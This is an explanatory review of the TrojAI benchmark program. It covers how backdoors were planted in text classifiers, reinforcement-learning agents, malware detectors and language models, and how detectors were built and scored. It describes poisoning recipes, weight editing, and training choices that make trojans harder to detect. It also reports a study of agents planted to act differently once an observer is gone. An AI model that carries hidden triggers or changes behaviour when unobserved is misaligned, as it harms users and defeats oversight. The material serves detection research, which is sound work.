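For text, the program began with networks that each did a single task. Some judged whether a review was positive or negative, some marked the names of people and places, and some answered a question by picking out a passage from a text. As the trigger, the builders inserted a word or short phrase somewhere in the input, much as they added a polygon to an image. The program did not try a text equivalent of the colour filter, which might be a change in the style of the whole passage.

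Some of the phrases were meaningless strings of words, and others were common idioms. Reese and colleagues describe a tradeoff between them. A meaningless string will almost never appear by chance, so the attacker controls when the trojan goes off, but a reader may notice the odd text. An idiom attracts no attention, but an ordinary user will eventually write it and set off the trojan by accident.

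Text also makes trigger inversion harder. In an image, a search program can make a pixel slightly redder, calculate whether that moves the output towards the target class, and improve the whole patch in small steps. A network processes text as a series of separate words or word fragments, so the program can't adjust a word in the same gradual way.

No type of text trigger was the hardest to detect in every round. In the question-answering round of September 2021, the analysed detectors correctly classified 91% of the models with word triggers but only 77% of those with phrase triggers. In the round on names four months earlier, accuracy was 47% for a type of word trigger labelled "word1", by far the hardest, and 78% for single-character triggers. By the question-answering round of August 2023, the choice of trigger changed the accuracy of the analysed detectors by no more than 2%. A finding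 that phrases are harder to detect than words therefore holds only for a particular task and the detectors of the time.

The program later moved on to large language models, whose triggers can call up whole passages of text instead of a wrong label.

### Agents that walk into lava

The builders planted trojans in reinforcement-learning agents by mixing clean and poisoned environments, as Karra and colleagues did with their Boxing agent. Reese and colleagues stress that the change to the reward is the most important and sometimes the only one needed.

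Their LavaWorld environment is a small grid with a line of lava across it. The agent starts in the top-left corner and has to reach a green square in the bottom-right corner, crossing the lava at the one safe square. It receives a 7 × 7 view of the squares in front of it, encoded as numbers. The reward for reaching the green square is

R = 1 − 0.9 · t/T

where *t* is the number of steps taken and *T* is the maximum allowed. An agent that arrives at step 20 of 100 earns 0.82. Stepping into lava ends the attempt with a reward of 0.

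The trigger multiplies every number in the view by a constant and adds another constant. When it is present, the agent earns its reward for stepping into lava and nothing for reaching the green square. A trojaned agent therefore crosses safely in normal conditions and walks into the lava when the trigger appears. This description is a better guide for rebuilding the environment than the formula Reese and colleagues print beside it, which replaces R with 1 − R only where R is above 0. That formula would reward the agent for reaching the green square late and never for touching lava.

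With a trigger like the one in Boxing, an attacker would have to alter the signal between the agent's sensors and its network. In *Poisoning Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents with In-Distribution Triggers* (2021), Ashcraft and Karra proposed triggers that can occur naturally in the environment. Reese and colleagues tried this in Randomized LavaWorld, where lava squares are scattered at random. The trigger is five lava squares in the shape of a cross, which can appear by chance but rarely does. Once the cross is in view, the agent earns a reward only by stepping into one of those five squares. In a comparable real setting, an attacker could arrange objects in the scene without tampering with the sensors. This makes the defender's job harder, because checking for impossible inputs would not reveal the trigger.

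The other two environments made the trigger harder to reconstruct. In Colorful Memory, the agent sees an object in a room, walks down a corridor and has to turn towards a matching object at the end. The walls have random colours, and the trigger is a certain pattern of grey squares. The agent can no longer see the pattern when it chooses which way to turn, so it has to remember whether it passed the pattern. A single view therefore may not reveal the trojan, and a detector may have to examine a sequence of views.

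The last environment was a modified version of Safety Gymnasium, a physics simulation in which a wheeled robot drives towards a green target and avoids a red obstacle. Other objects wander at random without getting in its way. The trigger is their movement. If they follow the robot or stay at its sides, it drives at the obstacle. Reese and colleagues compare these objects to bystanders waiting to set off a hidden behaviour in an autonomous vehicle.

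The team also tried to produce what the philosopher Nick Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which a system behaves well while people can still stop it and pursues its own aims once they cannot. They built environments in which a signal or a second agent stood for the observer, and set the rewards so that an agent would score higher by changing its behaviour when the observer was gone. No agent learned to do this through ordinary training, but the team could easily plant similar behaviour by poisoning the training or having the agent imitate examples. These planted versions can be used to test detectors, but a detector that finds them might still miss a treacherous turn that developed on its own. The failure to produce one through ordinary training is weak evidence that it cannot happen, since the agents were small and the environments simple.

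Work on groups of agents was even briefer. Ashcraft and Karra planted a trojan in one agent in a pursuit game by retraining that agent with an altered reward. Reese and colleagues expect trojans to be much harder to identify if several agents could share the harmful behaviour among them, but the program did not test this at length.

### Malware that has to keep working

Several later rounds used networks that inspect files or network traffic for malware. Altering a few bytes of a program may stop it from running, a problem that hardly arises when a polygon is added to a picture of a sign. Reese and colleagues therefore allowed only triggers that a real file could contain.

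In the PDF round, the network received only 135 measurements of each document, such as the number of pages and of embedded scripts, and judged from these whether the document was malicious. The trigger was a particular combination of values for 3 to 30 of these measurements. The builders kept a poisoned example only if they could confirm with software that a valid PDF could have those values. For Android apps, they restricted the trigger to the file in which an app declares the permissions and hardware it needs. For network traffic, they changed the contents of a packet but not its headers.

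Most of these rounds also used clean-label poisoning, in which every training label is correct, so checking the labels would not reveal the poisoning. The builders put the trigger into harmless files and labeled them "harmless". The network learned to treat the trigger as a sign of a harmless file and could then classify a malicious file with the trigger as harmless.

The trigger in one round had a different effect. The networks in that round identified which packer, a program that compresses and disguises software, had produced a piece of malware. The trigger, an extra block of bytes in the file, made the network more likely to name UPX, a common packer.

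It was hard to predict which of these trojans would be difficult to detect. While designing the Android round, the builders tried several existing detectors on their own models. The best had a ROC-AUC of 0.87, meaning it gave a random trojaned model a higher score than a random clean one 87% of the time, but its ROC-AUC was only 0.62 on one type of trigger. Yet when the round opened, 20 submitted detectors passed the performance threshold with an average of 0.948, and one team's three detectors averaged 0.998. In the network-traffic round of March 2024, Reese and colleagues had to lower the threshold to have anything to analyse, and only one team met the lower threshold, with an average of 0.814.

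### Changing the weights or the architecture

The rounds described so far planted their trojans through training, with poisoned data or a poisoned environment. An attacker can also edit a finished model's weights directly. Reese and colleagues review ways of planting trojans that were adapted from methods for correcting single facts in a language model. One of these, BadEdit, needed only 15 clean examples and their poisoned counterparts. In models of 1.5 and 6 billion parameters, its attack success rate was often near 100%, with almost no loss of normal performance.

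This leaves a defender with no large poisoned data set or suspicious training run to find. Weight analysis may also fail if the detector learned from models trained on poisoned data, because an edit to a few layers may leave different traces. The best defence would be to compare the model with a trusted copy of the original, which would reveal any edit. Some TrojAI rounds, including those on object detection, started from public pre-trained models. Reese and colleagues report that building many models from one source made detection significantly easier, because a detector could examine how the weights had changed from the original. A buyer of a model based on a well-known public one could often do the same.

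Grimes and colleagues edited models so that a topic, such as computer science, acts as the trigger. Many different questions about the topic would activate the trojan, so a program that searches for a fixed phrase has no single phrase to recover.

Hidden behaviour can also be built into a network's architecture, the plan of how its parts connect. Inspecting the weights might then reveal nothing unusual. The TrojAI program left these trojans out, reasoning that most models use a published architecture, so a buyer can compare a model with the published version and ask the supplier to justify any difference. That works well for a standard image classifier but less well for a custom design, which has no published version, so an expert would have to read the code.

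## Building a population of clean and trojaned models

A detector that finds the trojan in one network may have done so by chance. To learn how often it is right and which trojans it misses, researchers run it on hundreds of networks. NIST's *image-classification-jun2020* (2020), which documents the first TrojAI round, treats such a collection as a designed experiment, in which the builders vary certain factors, such as the size of the trigger, and observe how the detectors' scores change. Each data point is a whole trained network, labeled clean or trojaned.

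Reese and colleagues count 27 datasets with 19,264 models, roughly half of them trojaned. The weights alone take up 3,258.6 gigabytes. The builders also trained 28,235 leftover models, which were surplus or missed the criteria for release. These six datasets give an idea of the range:

| Dataset | Task | Training models | Test models | Holdout models | Average size of a model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
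| cyber-pdf-dec2022 | spotting malicious PDFs | 120 | 120 | 120 | 0.2 MB |
| rl-lavaworld-jul2023 | crossing a grid with lava | 238 | 238 | 238 | 0.3 MB |
| nlp-sentiment-classification-mar2021 | judging reviews | 1,656 | 504 | 504 | 13 MB |
| image-classification-jun2020 | sorting traffic signs | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 103 MB |
| object-detection-feb2023 | finding objects in images | 121 | 185 | 180 | 295 MB |
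| llm-pretrain-apr2024 | generating text | 12 | 12 | none | 12.7 GB |

The largest models have up to 9 billion parameters. The three language-model datasets contain a quarter of the program's stored weights but only 1% of its models, so the experiments on the largest models have very few data points.

### Choosing what to vary

Each network in the first round sorted traffic signs into five classes, which the builders picked from about 600 invented signs. Half of the networks had a trojan, with a polygon on the sign as the trigger. NIST varied three factors:

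- the architecture, which was ResNet50, Inception-v3 or DenseNet-121
- the size of the trigger, either 2–10% or 16–24% of the sign's area
- the poisoning rate, either 5–15% or 45–55% of the images in the target class

The design combines every architecture with both trigger sizes and both poisoning rates, for 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 combinations. If the builders had put all the large triggers in ResNet50 networks, nobody could tell whether the trigger size or the architecture had made a trojan easier to find. Drawing each value at random from a range prevents a detector from relying on one exact trigger size, and the gap between the two ranges keeps the groups distinct.

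The poisoning rate here is the share of the target class made up of triggered images, which is a different base from the one in the MNIST study. Suppose each of the five classes has 1,000 clean images. At a 50% rate, the builder must add 1,000 triggered images to the target class, which is a sixth of the enlarged training set of 6,000. In the MNIST study, a 50% rate probably came to only about 5% of the training set.

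NIST chose the polygon's shape and colour at random and recorded both. The training images also varied in ways that any competent network should handle, including weather, viewing angle, image noise and rotations of up to 30 degrees. A metadata file lists the recorded values for each model, so researchers can look for patterns that the builders did not plan to study.

NIST plotted the detectors' errors against each of the three main factors and saw no clear pattern. This is only weak evidence that trigger size and poisoning rate don't matter, because NIST judged the plots by eye and could have missed a modest effect. The round may also have been too easy to reveal one. *TrojAI Round 1 Completion* (TrojAI, 2020) reported a ROC-AUC of 0.97 for the leading team on the holdout models, and a detector that good makes too few mistakes to show what causes them.

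For the second round, NIST replaced all three factors with the number of classes (5–15 or 15–25), the type of trigger (polygon or colour filter) and the number of source classes (one, two or all). Architecture and poisoning rate became recorded features, with more than 20 architectures and poisoning rates that ranged from 1% to 50%. This made the population more varied but comparisons between architectures less precise, because the 552 trojaned training models included only about 25 of each architecture.

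The share of trojaned models is a design choice too. Equal numbers of clean and trojaned models let the builders measure misses and false alarms with similar precision, but no real market is half trojaned. If a detector catches 90% of trojans and wrongly flags 10% of clean models, nine out of ten of its alarms are correct when half the models are trojaned. If only one of 1,000 downloaded models were trojaned, the same detector would raise about 100 false alarms and probably one correct one.

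### Which networks qualify

Training does not always produce a usable model, so the builders set minimum standards. In the first round, both clean and trojaned networks had to classify more than 99% of ordinary images correctly, which NIST calls human-level accuracy.

The trojan in a trojaned network also has to work. The U.S. Department of Commerce's record of the leftover models lists both accuracy and attack success rate among the criteria for release. NIST's documentation for the first round gives no figure for attack success, which makes a detector's misses harder to interpret.

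According to NIST, the software bug that left two of the first round's test models without a trigger did the same to two training models. Two wrong labels among 500 do little harm to a team developing a detector. In the test set, however, only 50 models were labeled "poisoned", so a perfect detector would have appeared to miss 4% of the trojans. Testing every trojan would catch such errors only if the triggered images used in the test did not come from the same faulty code.

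### Training, test and holdout models

The builders divided most populations into three sets. They published the training models with their labels so that teams could develop detectors, and kept the test models on NIST's servers. They also withheld a holdout set, because a team can learn about the test models from its scores without seeing them. Reese and colleagues report that a team could submit a detector roughly every 12 hours. The team could gradually fit its detector to the test models by keeping only the changes that raised its score. A detector fitted this way would do worse on the holdout set than on the test set.

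The first round had 1,000 training models, 100 test models and 100 holdout models. With 100 test models, the score of a detector that is right 90% of the time has a margin of error of about 6 percentage points. The third round's 288 test models reduced this to about 3.5 points. Finer comparisons remained difficult. For example, the first round's 50 trojaned test models included only about four for each of the 12 combinations of factors.

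Over time the builders published fewer training models. The sentiment round of April 2021 had 48, with 480 in each of the test and holdout sets, and in some later rounds teams received only one clean and one trojaned model. Reese and colleagues wanted to encourage detectors that work without a large collection of labelled examples, since a real buyer is unlikely to have one. But the change also made the rounds harder to compare, because a drop in scores could come from a new kind of trojan or from the smaller training set.

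The holdout set cannot reveal every kind of overfitting. In the early rounds, NIST drew the test models from the same distribution as the training models, with the same software and kinds of trigger. A detector that had learned to recognize a quirk in how these trojans were built would do equally well on new models with the same quirk. NIST therefore warns that a leaderboard score applies only to that dataset and does not measure a detector's general quality.

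### Mistakes that look like trojans

A detector can also score well or badly for reasons unrelated to trojans. If a clean network was poorly trained and often confuses two similar signs, a search for triggers will find a tiny patch that makes the network mistake one sign for the other, and raise a false alarm. Reese and colleagues found that many of the program's false positives were of this kind. The teams had to add filters to their detectors to remove them.

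Poor accuracy in the models can also make a detector look better than it is. Planting a trojan may lower a network's accuracy, as it did in the original traffic-sign experiment. If the trojaned models in a test set made more mistakes on ordinary inputs than the clean ones, a program could separate the two groups by counting mistakes, even if it couldn't detect trojans.

Requiring more than 99% accuracy from every model limits both problems. Clean networks confuse fewer classes, and the accuracies of any two models differ by less than a percentage point. A detector would have trouble measuring a gap that small. In the second round, each network came with 10 or 20 example images per class. On 200 images, a network with 99.2% accuracy makes 1.6 mistakes on average and one with 99.9% accuracy makes 0.2, so many pairs of networks would be indistinguishable by accuracy.

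A network that is accurate on ordinary images can still be vulnerable to adversarial examples, though, and a detector can mistake these for a trigger. According to *Round 3 is Now Live!* (Kulp-McDowall, 2020), false positives in the second round were one reason the organisers moved directly to a third in October 2020. The third round kept the design of the second and added adversarial training.

### How adversarial training works

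In adversarial training, a program alters some of the training images to make the network fail and then teaches the network to give the correct label anyway. The goal is to choose the network's weights θ to minimise

average over (x, y) of max loss(f(x + δ; θ), y), where every value in δ is between −ε and ε

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and δ is the change to its pixels. The maximum is over all permitted changes, so the network learns from the most damaging change that the program can find for each image. The limit ε keeps the changes small. NIST's *image-classification-dec2020* (2020) lists limits of 4/255, 8/255 and 16/255, which allow each colour value to move by up to 4, 8 or 16 levels on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

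Finding the worst possible change exactly would take too long, so the builders used two approximations. One, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates which direction to change each pixel to increase the loss, takes a small step that way and repeats. If a step takes a pixel past the limit, the program moves it back to the limit. The third round used 2, 4, 8 or 16 equal steps totalling 2ε, enough to move a pixel from one end of its permitted range to the other.

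The fast gradient method takes only one step, so training is much quicker. TrojAI explains that researchers at first avoided it for adversarial training because its attacks were less effective. It adds that the method works if it starts from a random change within the limit. In the third round, the single step was 1.2ε long.

NIST also varied the strength of this training. The program altered the images in either 10% or 30% of the batches. Combining three limits, two shares of batches and four step counts gave 24 versions of PGD, and the fast method added another 6. This let the organisers study whether the way a network was made robust affects how easily a detector finds its trojan.

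The method trains a network to resist faint changes across the whole image, but a polygon or sticker completely replaces the pixels in a small area. A red patch on a white sign can shift some colour values by more than 200 levels, far beyond the limit of 16. A network that resists the faint changes may therefore not resist the patch. This may partly explain why Reese and colleagues still saw false positives throughout the program.

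### The price of tidier models

Adversarial training lets researchers study planted triggers with less interference from weaknesses that nobody planted. TrojAI's guide acknowledges that this training also hides the harder problem of finding trojans in models with more of those weaknesses, where a detector has to distinguish planted triggers from natural ones.

Many suppliers do not use adversarial training, and many useful networks fall short of 99% accuracy because their task is difficult. The clean network in the original traffic-sign experiment, which worked on real photographs, averaged 90.0% accuracy and would have failed the first round's standard. A detector's false-alarm rate is therefore probably lower on the TrojAI models than on the messier models a buyer has to check.

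One way to measure the difference is to run the same detector on a robust population and an ordinary one. The second and third rounds came close to this test, because their designs were otherwise the same and the organisers automatically ran the detectors they still had on the new models. But teams had developed those detectors on the second round's models, so a change in a detector's false-alarm rate could be due to adversarial training itself or to the detector having been developed without adversarially trained networks.

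### Training from scratch or from a shared base

Reese and colleagues trained networks from scratch whenever they could, giving each one different random starting weights. For object detectors and large language models, they started from public pre-trained models and fine-tuned them, which means training them further on a smaller set of examples. Training every language model from scratch would have cost too much.

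Networks trained from scratch are difficult to compare weight by weight because the order of the neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two neurons along with all their connections changes the network's list of weights but not its outputs, so two networks that do the same task may have weights that look unrelated. Some of the program's weight-analysis methods therefore sorted the weights before comparing them.

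Models fine-tuned from the same base mostly keep its neurons in the same order, and Reese and colleagues observed that their weights moved only slightly. Subtracting the base model's weights therefore leaves a small difference, which contains the effects of the trojan and any other fine-tuning. A fair test has to include clean models that went through similar fine-tuning, because otherwise a detector could succeed by checking whether the weights had changed.

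Reese and colleagues report that weight analysis worked well on the fine-tuned models, while trigger inversion worked better on models trained from scratch. They attribute this to the lack of a common reference model for the models trained from scratch. That explains why weight analysis had difficulty with them, but trigger inversion does not need a reference model, so it is unclear why it should do better on them.

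The comparison is also hard to interpret because the fine-tuned models were often larger and did different tasks. A shared base makes weight analysis easier, but weight analysis also loses power on large models, so the two effects oppose each other in a large fine-tuned model. A round that trained the same architecture in both ways would separate them.

It is debatable which kind of population is more realistic. Reese and colleagues preferred training from scratch partly because they considered it a harder and more realistic test. But they also describe an attacker who downloads a model from the public repository Hugging Face, fine-tunes it to add a trojan and uploads it under a similar name. For a buyer who might download that model, a population built from a shared base is more realistic. A buyer whose supplier trained a network from scratch or kept the base model private has no original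 weights to subtract from the model's.

A shared base also makes the models less independent as data points. A hundred networks fine-tuned from one model inherit the same quirks, so a detector that classifies them all correctly may have learned only about that base. Researchers would learn more by testing it on models from a second base than on another hundred from the first.

### The models left out

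Reese and colleagues list the leftover models, those trained but not released, for ten rounds. In those rounds the builders released 9,243 models, about one in four of those they trained, and held back 28,235. More than half of the leftovers, 15,464, came from the sentiment round of March 2021. The Android malware round had 5,469 leftovers and only 360 released models. These figures do not give a failure rate, because many of the leftovers were good models that the builders did not need.

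Rejecting failed trojans is reasonable because an attacker would also discard a network that did not work normally or respond reliably to the trigger. This reasoning is weaker for an attacker who can try the trigger many times. Such an attacker might accept a trojan that works on one input in five, even if it falls below the builders' threshold. A good score on strong trojans does not show that a detector would catch this weaker one.

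The case is even weaker for clean models. A supplier has no reason to discard a clean network with 95% accuracy if that is good enough for the customer. Excluding such networks from the benchmark removes some of the models most likely to cause false alarms.

Rejecting models can also distort the comparison between factors, because some settings yield far fewer usable networks than others, as in the MNIST study. A builder who trains the same number of networks for every setting will have very few usable ones from the hard settings. Training more networks for those settings evens out the numbers, but the networks that pass are still an unusual selection. Publishing the share that passed under each setting, as the MNIST study did, at least lets readers see where rejection might have distorted the comparison.

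The leftover models can be downloaded, but the Department of Commerce warns that they may be poorly trained and unfit for their stated purpose, and advises users to check each model's metadata. Some of the trojans may not work, so these models would make a poor test of whether a detector finds trojans. But any clean models among them that missed the accuracy standard could help measure false alarms. If a detector often flags these but rarely flags the released clean models, it is probably reacting to poor training.

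## Running detectors and reading their scores

NIST ran the teams' detectors on its own computers, using test models that the teams never saw. Reese and colleagues call this sequestered evaluation. Each team packed its detector and the software it needed into a container, a single file that runs the same way on any suitable machine, and shared it with NIST through Google Drive. A program at NIST checked for new files about every ten minutes, copied each one to a virtual machine with its own graphics processor, and ran it on the test models. It then posted the scores on a public leaderboard.

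The virtual machine had no network connection while the detector ran. This protected NIST, which was running outsiders' code on government computers, and stopped the detector from looking anything up or sending out the test models.

When research code crashes, its author often has to restart it. NIST therefore set up a small debugging server that ran a detector on a few of the published training models with a short time limit, so that teams could find errors before the full test. Official entries also had to be able to retrain on a new set of similar models, which kept them usable after the round.

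Reese and colleagues rejected take-home testing, in which teams would have received the test models without labels and sent back their answers. This would have been simpler, but researchers could have examined the doubtful models by hand. Someone who studies a model's inputs and outputs may notice a trojan that the detector missed, so the score would partly measure the researcher's skill. The program's goal was tools that work without an expert.

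Because every detector ran at NIST, there were also strict time limits. In the object-detection round of August 2022, a detector had ten minutes per model, while existing methods such as Neural Cleanse would have needed 50 hours on average. A buyer with one important model might be willing to wait 50 hours, so speed counts for more on the leaderboard than it would for some buyers.

### Cross-entropy and ROC-AUC

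A detector gives each model a number *p* between 0 and 1, its estimated probability that the model has a trojan. In the early rounds NIST ranked detectors mainly by cross-entropy. For one model this is

−ln(p) if the model has a trojan, and −ln(1 − p) if it is clean

and the detector's score is the average over all the test models. Lower is better, and a detector that always answers 0.5 scores 0.69. Here is a made-up test with two clean and two trojaned models:

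| Model | Truth | p | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | clean | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| B | clean | 0.6 | 0.92 |
| C | trojaned | 0.5 | 0.69 |
| D | trojaned | 0.9 | 0.11 |

The average is 0.48.

ROC-AUC depends only on the order of the detector's scores. It is the fraction of pairs of one trojaned and one clean model in which the trojaned model has the higher score, with ties counting as half. Trojaned model C scores above clean model A but below clean model B, and trojaned model D scores above both, so three of the four pairs are in the right order and the ROC-AUC is 0.75. Random guessing gives a ROC-AUC of 0.5 on average.

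Halving all four numbers doesn't change their order, so the ROC-AUC stays at 0.75, but the cross-entropy rises to 0.66. Anyone who treats 0.5 or more as a warning would now miss both trojans.

Cross-entropy penalizes confident mistakes heavily. Assigning a clean model a trojan probability of 0.999 gives a loss of 6.9, while assigning it 0.9 gives a loss of only 2.3, although both would lead to the same false alarm. Teams quickly learned to avoid extreme probabilities. In the traffic-sign round of September 2022, one team lowered its cross-entropy from 0.35 to 0.26 between its 30th and 44th submissions, while its ROC-AUC rose only from 0.959 to 0.966.

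The PDF malware round of December 2022 is an even clearer example. The entry with the lowest cross-entropy, 0.147, gave every model a trojan probability of either 0 or 0.92, and its ROC-AUC was 0.958. If half of the 120 test models were trojaned, the cross-entropy and ROC-AUC both match a detector that flagged every trojaned model and five clean ones. Another entry had a much worse cross-entropy, 0.244, but the round's best ROC-AUC, 0.992.

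The program eventually made ROC-AUC its main measure so that teams would work on separating clean from trojaned models instead of adjusting their probabilities. This made sense for comparing research methods, but ROC-AUC doesn't help a buyer choose the score at which to reject a model.

### The best detectors by task

Weight-analysis detectors summarise each layer of a network with statistics, such as its smallest, largest and average weight, and feed them to a classifier trained on labelled models. A version by the ICSI team finished the whole PDF malware round in 613 seconds, while trigger inversion needs a new search for every model.

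These are the best ROC-AUC scores that Reese and colleagues list for the two methods in eight rounds:

| Round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| mixed text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| object detection, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| traffic signs, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| object detection, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| LavaWorld agents, July 2023 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
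| Android malware, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| network traffic, 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| large language models, April 2024 | none listed | 1.00 |

It is not always clear whether the weight-analysis scores come from the sequestered models, so small differences between the columns mean little. The columns also overlap in method. The LavaWorld detector, listed under trigger inversion, measured how small changes in the agent's view affected the agent's choice of action and estimate of future reward, rather than searching for a trigger. These measurements revealed agents that had no reason to avoid lava.

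The two object-detection rounds show how much weight analysis depends on having similar models to learn from. The August 2022 round had two architectures and one data set, and weight analysis did as well as trigger inversion. The February 2023 round had more of both, and weight analysis's score fell to 0.75. A simpler method, which separated clean from trojaned weights with a straight line, dropped from 0.96 to between 0.51 and 0.56, barely better than guessing.

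That simpler method also supports the explanation that weight analysis benefits from a shared base model. In a separate 2022 competition, the method's ROC-AUC was 0.54 on handwritten-digit networks trained from random starting weights. Sorting the weights in each layer by size, so that the arbitrary order of the neurons no longer mattered, raised it to 0.87. On one architecture from the September 2022 round, sorting reduced it from 1.00 to 0.80. If those networks came from a common base, their neurons were already in matching order, and sorting discarded useful information about each weight's position.

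The best trigger-inversion method for object detectors, ODSCAN, came from a team at Purdue and the University of Massachusetts. It first picks out the few pairs of source and target class that look most suspicious, then runs a short search for a patch, increasingly concentrating on the boxes whose labels are closest to changing. These steps reduced the time per model to a few hundred seconds. ODSCAN also considers only polygon-shaped patches, because a blurred patch of colour may fail to activate a trojan that responds to one exact pattern. This restriction is reasonable for stickers on real objects, but because TrojAI's builders used polygons as triggers, it probably helps more on this benchmark than against an attacker who is free to choose the shape.

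A search program cannot change a word gradually, so for text, the same group's DBS method starts with a blend of all the words in the model's vocabulary, each with a weight, and adjusts the weights in small steps. It slowly forces the blend towards a single word, because an attacker could not type a blend. PICCOLO, which came earlier, also searches over blends, but does not need to recover the exact phrase. It looks for likely trigger words and then tests whether the model is abnormally sensitive to any of them. Reese and colleagues report a ROC-AUC of about 0.9 for PICCOLO on 3,839 models.

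### A perfect score on twelve language models

Four teams reached a ROC-AUC of 1.00 in the language-model round of April 2024. The trojans in that round made a model produce a fixed sentence. BAIT, another method from the Purdue group, searches for this sentence instead of the trigger. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the training that plants the trojan teaches the model to follow each token of the sentence with the next. Given the first token, the model tends to produce the rest even without the trigger.

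BAIT therefore adds each token in the vocabulary in turn to a set of ordinary prompts and lets the model continue. A clean model's continuation depends on the prompt, so BAIT flags a model if one added token leads to the same text with high probability whatever the prompt. In the group's wider tests on 125 models, BAIT had an average ROC-AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.61 for five older search methods the group adapted to the task.

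The perfect score is impressive but comes from only 12 test models. If six of them were clean, a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 39% would still have a 5% chance of flagging none of them. BAIT also relies on finding a fixed text, so it has much less to detect when a trojan makes a model write insecure code that is worded differently each time.

### Detectors that fit one round

NIST ran detectors on the training, test and holdout models to see how well they worked on unfamiliar models. In the traffic-sign round of February 2021, the first entry by a team from Perspecta, Purdue and Rutgers did badly. Its next three entries scored very well on the training models but poorly on the test and holdout models, which is typical of overfitting, where a program memorises its examples instead of learning what they have in common. Its fifth entry did worse on the training models but better on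 the other two sets, and passed the threshold for beating the round.

In the cases Reese and colleagues present, detectors did not score much better on the test models than on the holdout models. The main reason for keeping a holdout set was the concern that repeated submissions would let teams fit their detectors to the test set, which apparently had not happened in these cases.

A more serious problem appeared when NIST ran detectors on models from other rounds. A detector from ARM's team that did well in the third round did poorly on models from the second and fourth, even though all three rounds used traffic signs, which should have made transfer fairly easy. No third-round entry transferred well to the fourth. Some of the Perspecta team's fourth-round entries also did well on the second round's models and reasonably well on the third's. SRI's entries did well on the fourth round but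 not on the earlier two.

Some later detectors transferred better. SRI's detector for LavaWorld agents had a ROC-AUC of 0.99 on that task and, without any adjustment, 0.98 on the version with randomly placed lava. BAIT scored 1.00 on its first attempt at a revised set of language models. Both transfers were between closely related tasks, though. Adapting an image detector to text, or a text detector to images, still took substantial work.

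Even on familiar models, a detector's output can depend on how its makers set it up. Reese and colleagues varied six training settings of a weight-analysis detector from ICSI, one at a time, and retrained it 128 times for each setting. They ran every version on 119 models. They describe these models as object detectors, but the trigger types and scores match those of the PDF malware round.

Varying how many weight statistics each part of the classifier could use produced wrong answers 21% of the time. The figure was 10% for the learning rate, which controls how large a correction the classifier makes at each training step, and only 1% for the minimum number of examples behind each decision. At the settings its makers chose, the detector's ROC-AUC was 0.987. A team with hundreds of labelled models can find settings that good, but a buyer who retrains the detector for another kind of model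 may have no trojaned examples to test its settings on.

### Trojans that work only some of the time

Reese and colleagues used the leftover models from two rounds to test whether detectors would also catch trojans too weak for release.

In the question-answering round of August 2023, a trojan had to score above 0.75 on inputs with the trigger to be included. Most of the leftover trojans scored between 0.1 and 0.4. The researchers ran every detector submitted up to March 2024 on the models with these leftover trojans and on the round's clean models. The median drop in ROC-AUC was less than 0.05, so most detectors did nearly as well on trojans that usually failed as on those that met the threshold.

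The result was different in the language-model round, which had required trojans to have an attack success rate above 95%. The researchers found 12 leftover models in which every trigger fell short of that threshold, and used them to test the best detector from each of the four teams with perfect scores. The results varied widely, and the worst detector was close to guessing. Twelve models are weak evidence about any one detector, but they are enough to show that a perfect score on strong trojans may not carry over to weaker ones.

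### How hard the attacker trains

A trojan that works reliably can still be hard to detect. In *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models*, Yan, Mo and colleagues (2024) varied how intensely a model trained on the poisoned data. They first tested three detectors on 140 sentiment models from TrojAI's January 2022 round. PICCOLO caught 81% of the trojans and correctly identified 96% of the clean models as clean. DBS and a weight-analysis classifier each caught 69% of the trojans, and they correctly identified 83% and 100% of the clean models, respectively.

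Then they planted their own trojans in RoBERTa-base, a small language model, which they trained to classify film reviews or hate speech. The trigger was a rare word, a natural sentence or an unusual grammatical structure. They used three training recipes:

| Training | Poisoned share of training data | Learning rate | When training stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| moderate | 3% | 0.00001 | at 70% attack success |
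| aggressive | 3% | 0.00005 | after 200 passes through the data |
| conservative | 0.5% | 0.000005 | at 70% attack success |

Two tasks, three triggers and three detectors give 18 comparisons. Aggressive training made the trojan harder to detect than moderate training did in 12 of them, and conservative training did so also in 12. In the most extreme case, the weight-analysis classifier went from detecting every trojan to detecting none. On film reviews, PICCOLO detected almost no trojans even after moderate training, so in some comparisons detection could hardly get worse.

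Yan and colleagues explain the failures by what each detector looks for. DBS and PICCOLO improve a candidate trigger step by step, guided by small changes in the model's output. After aggressive training, the model responds only to the exact trigger, so a nearly correct candidate has no more effect than a completely wrong one, and the search gets no guidance. The long training also moves the weights far from those of both clean models and the trojaned models that the weight-analysis classifier was trained on. The classifier therefore fails to recognise the aggressively trained models as trojaned, even though their weights have changed more.

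After conservative training, the search can still find the trigger, but the model responds to it weakly, so a detector is likely to dismiss it. Yan and colleagues measured a cross-entropy for the attacker's chosen label of about 5.0 at the true trigger, against 0.6 after moderate training. The 5.0 is surprisingly high for a trojan that works 70% of the time. The 30% of inputs on which it fails would need to average at least 15, which means the model was almost certain of a different answer. They do not explain this, and they may have measured the cross-entropy and the success rate on different inputs.

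The TrojAI round used learning rates of 0.00001 to 0.00004 and poisoning rates of 1% to 10%. The new recipes use very long training but otherwise do not go far outside those ranges, and an attacker could use them without inventing anything. Benchmark builders tend to choose settings that let them plant trojans quickly and reliably, while an attacker only has to plant one and can spend more time hiding it.

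The experiment covered one small model and counted only missed trojans. It did not measure how often the detectors would flag clean models trained just as aggressively. A benchmark that adds these training recipes should apply them to clean models too, so that detectors cannot identify the trojaned models from the effects of long training alone.

### Scoring the removal of a trojan

A removal method has to stop the trigger from working without spoiling the model, so NIST combined the two aims in a score called fidelity:

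fidelity = (ASR before − ASR after) / ASR before × accuracy after / accuracy before

ASR is the attack success rate, and accuracy is measured on clean inputs. If a method cuts ASR from 95% to 19% and accuracy from 90% to 81%, it removes 80% of the ASR and keeps 90% of the accuracy, so its fidelity is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. For clean models, which have no trojan to remove, NIST sets the first factor to 1. For large language models, NIST replaces accuracy with the score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

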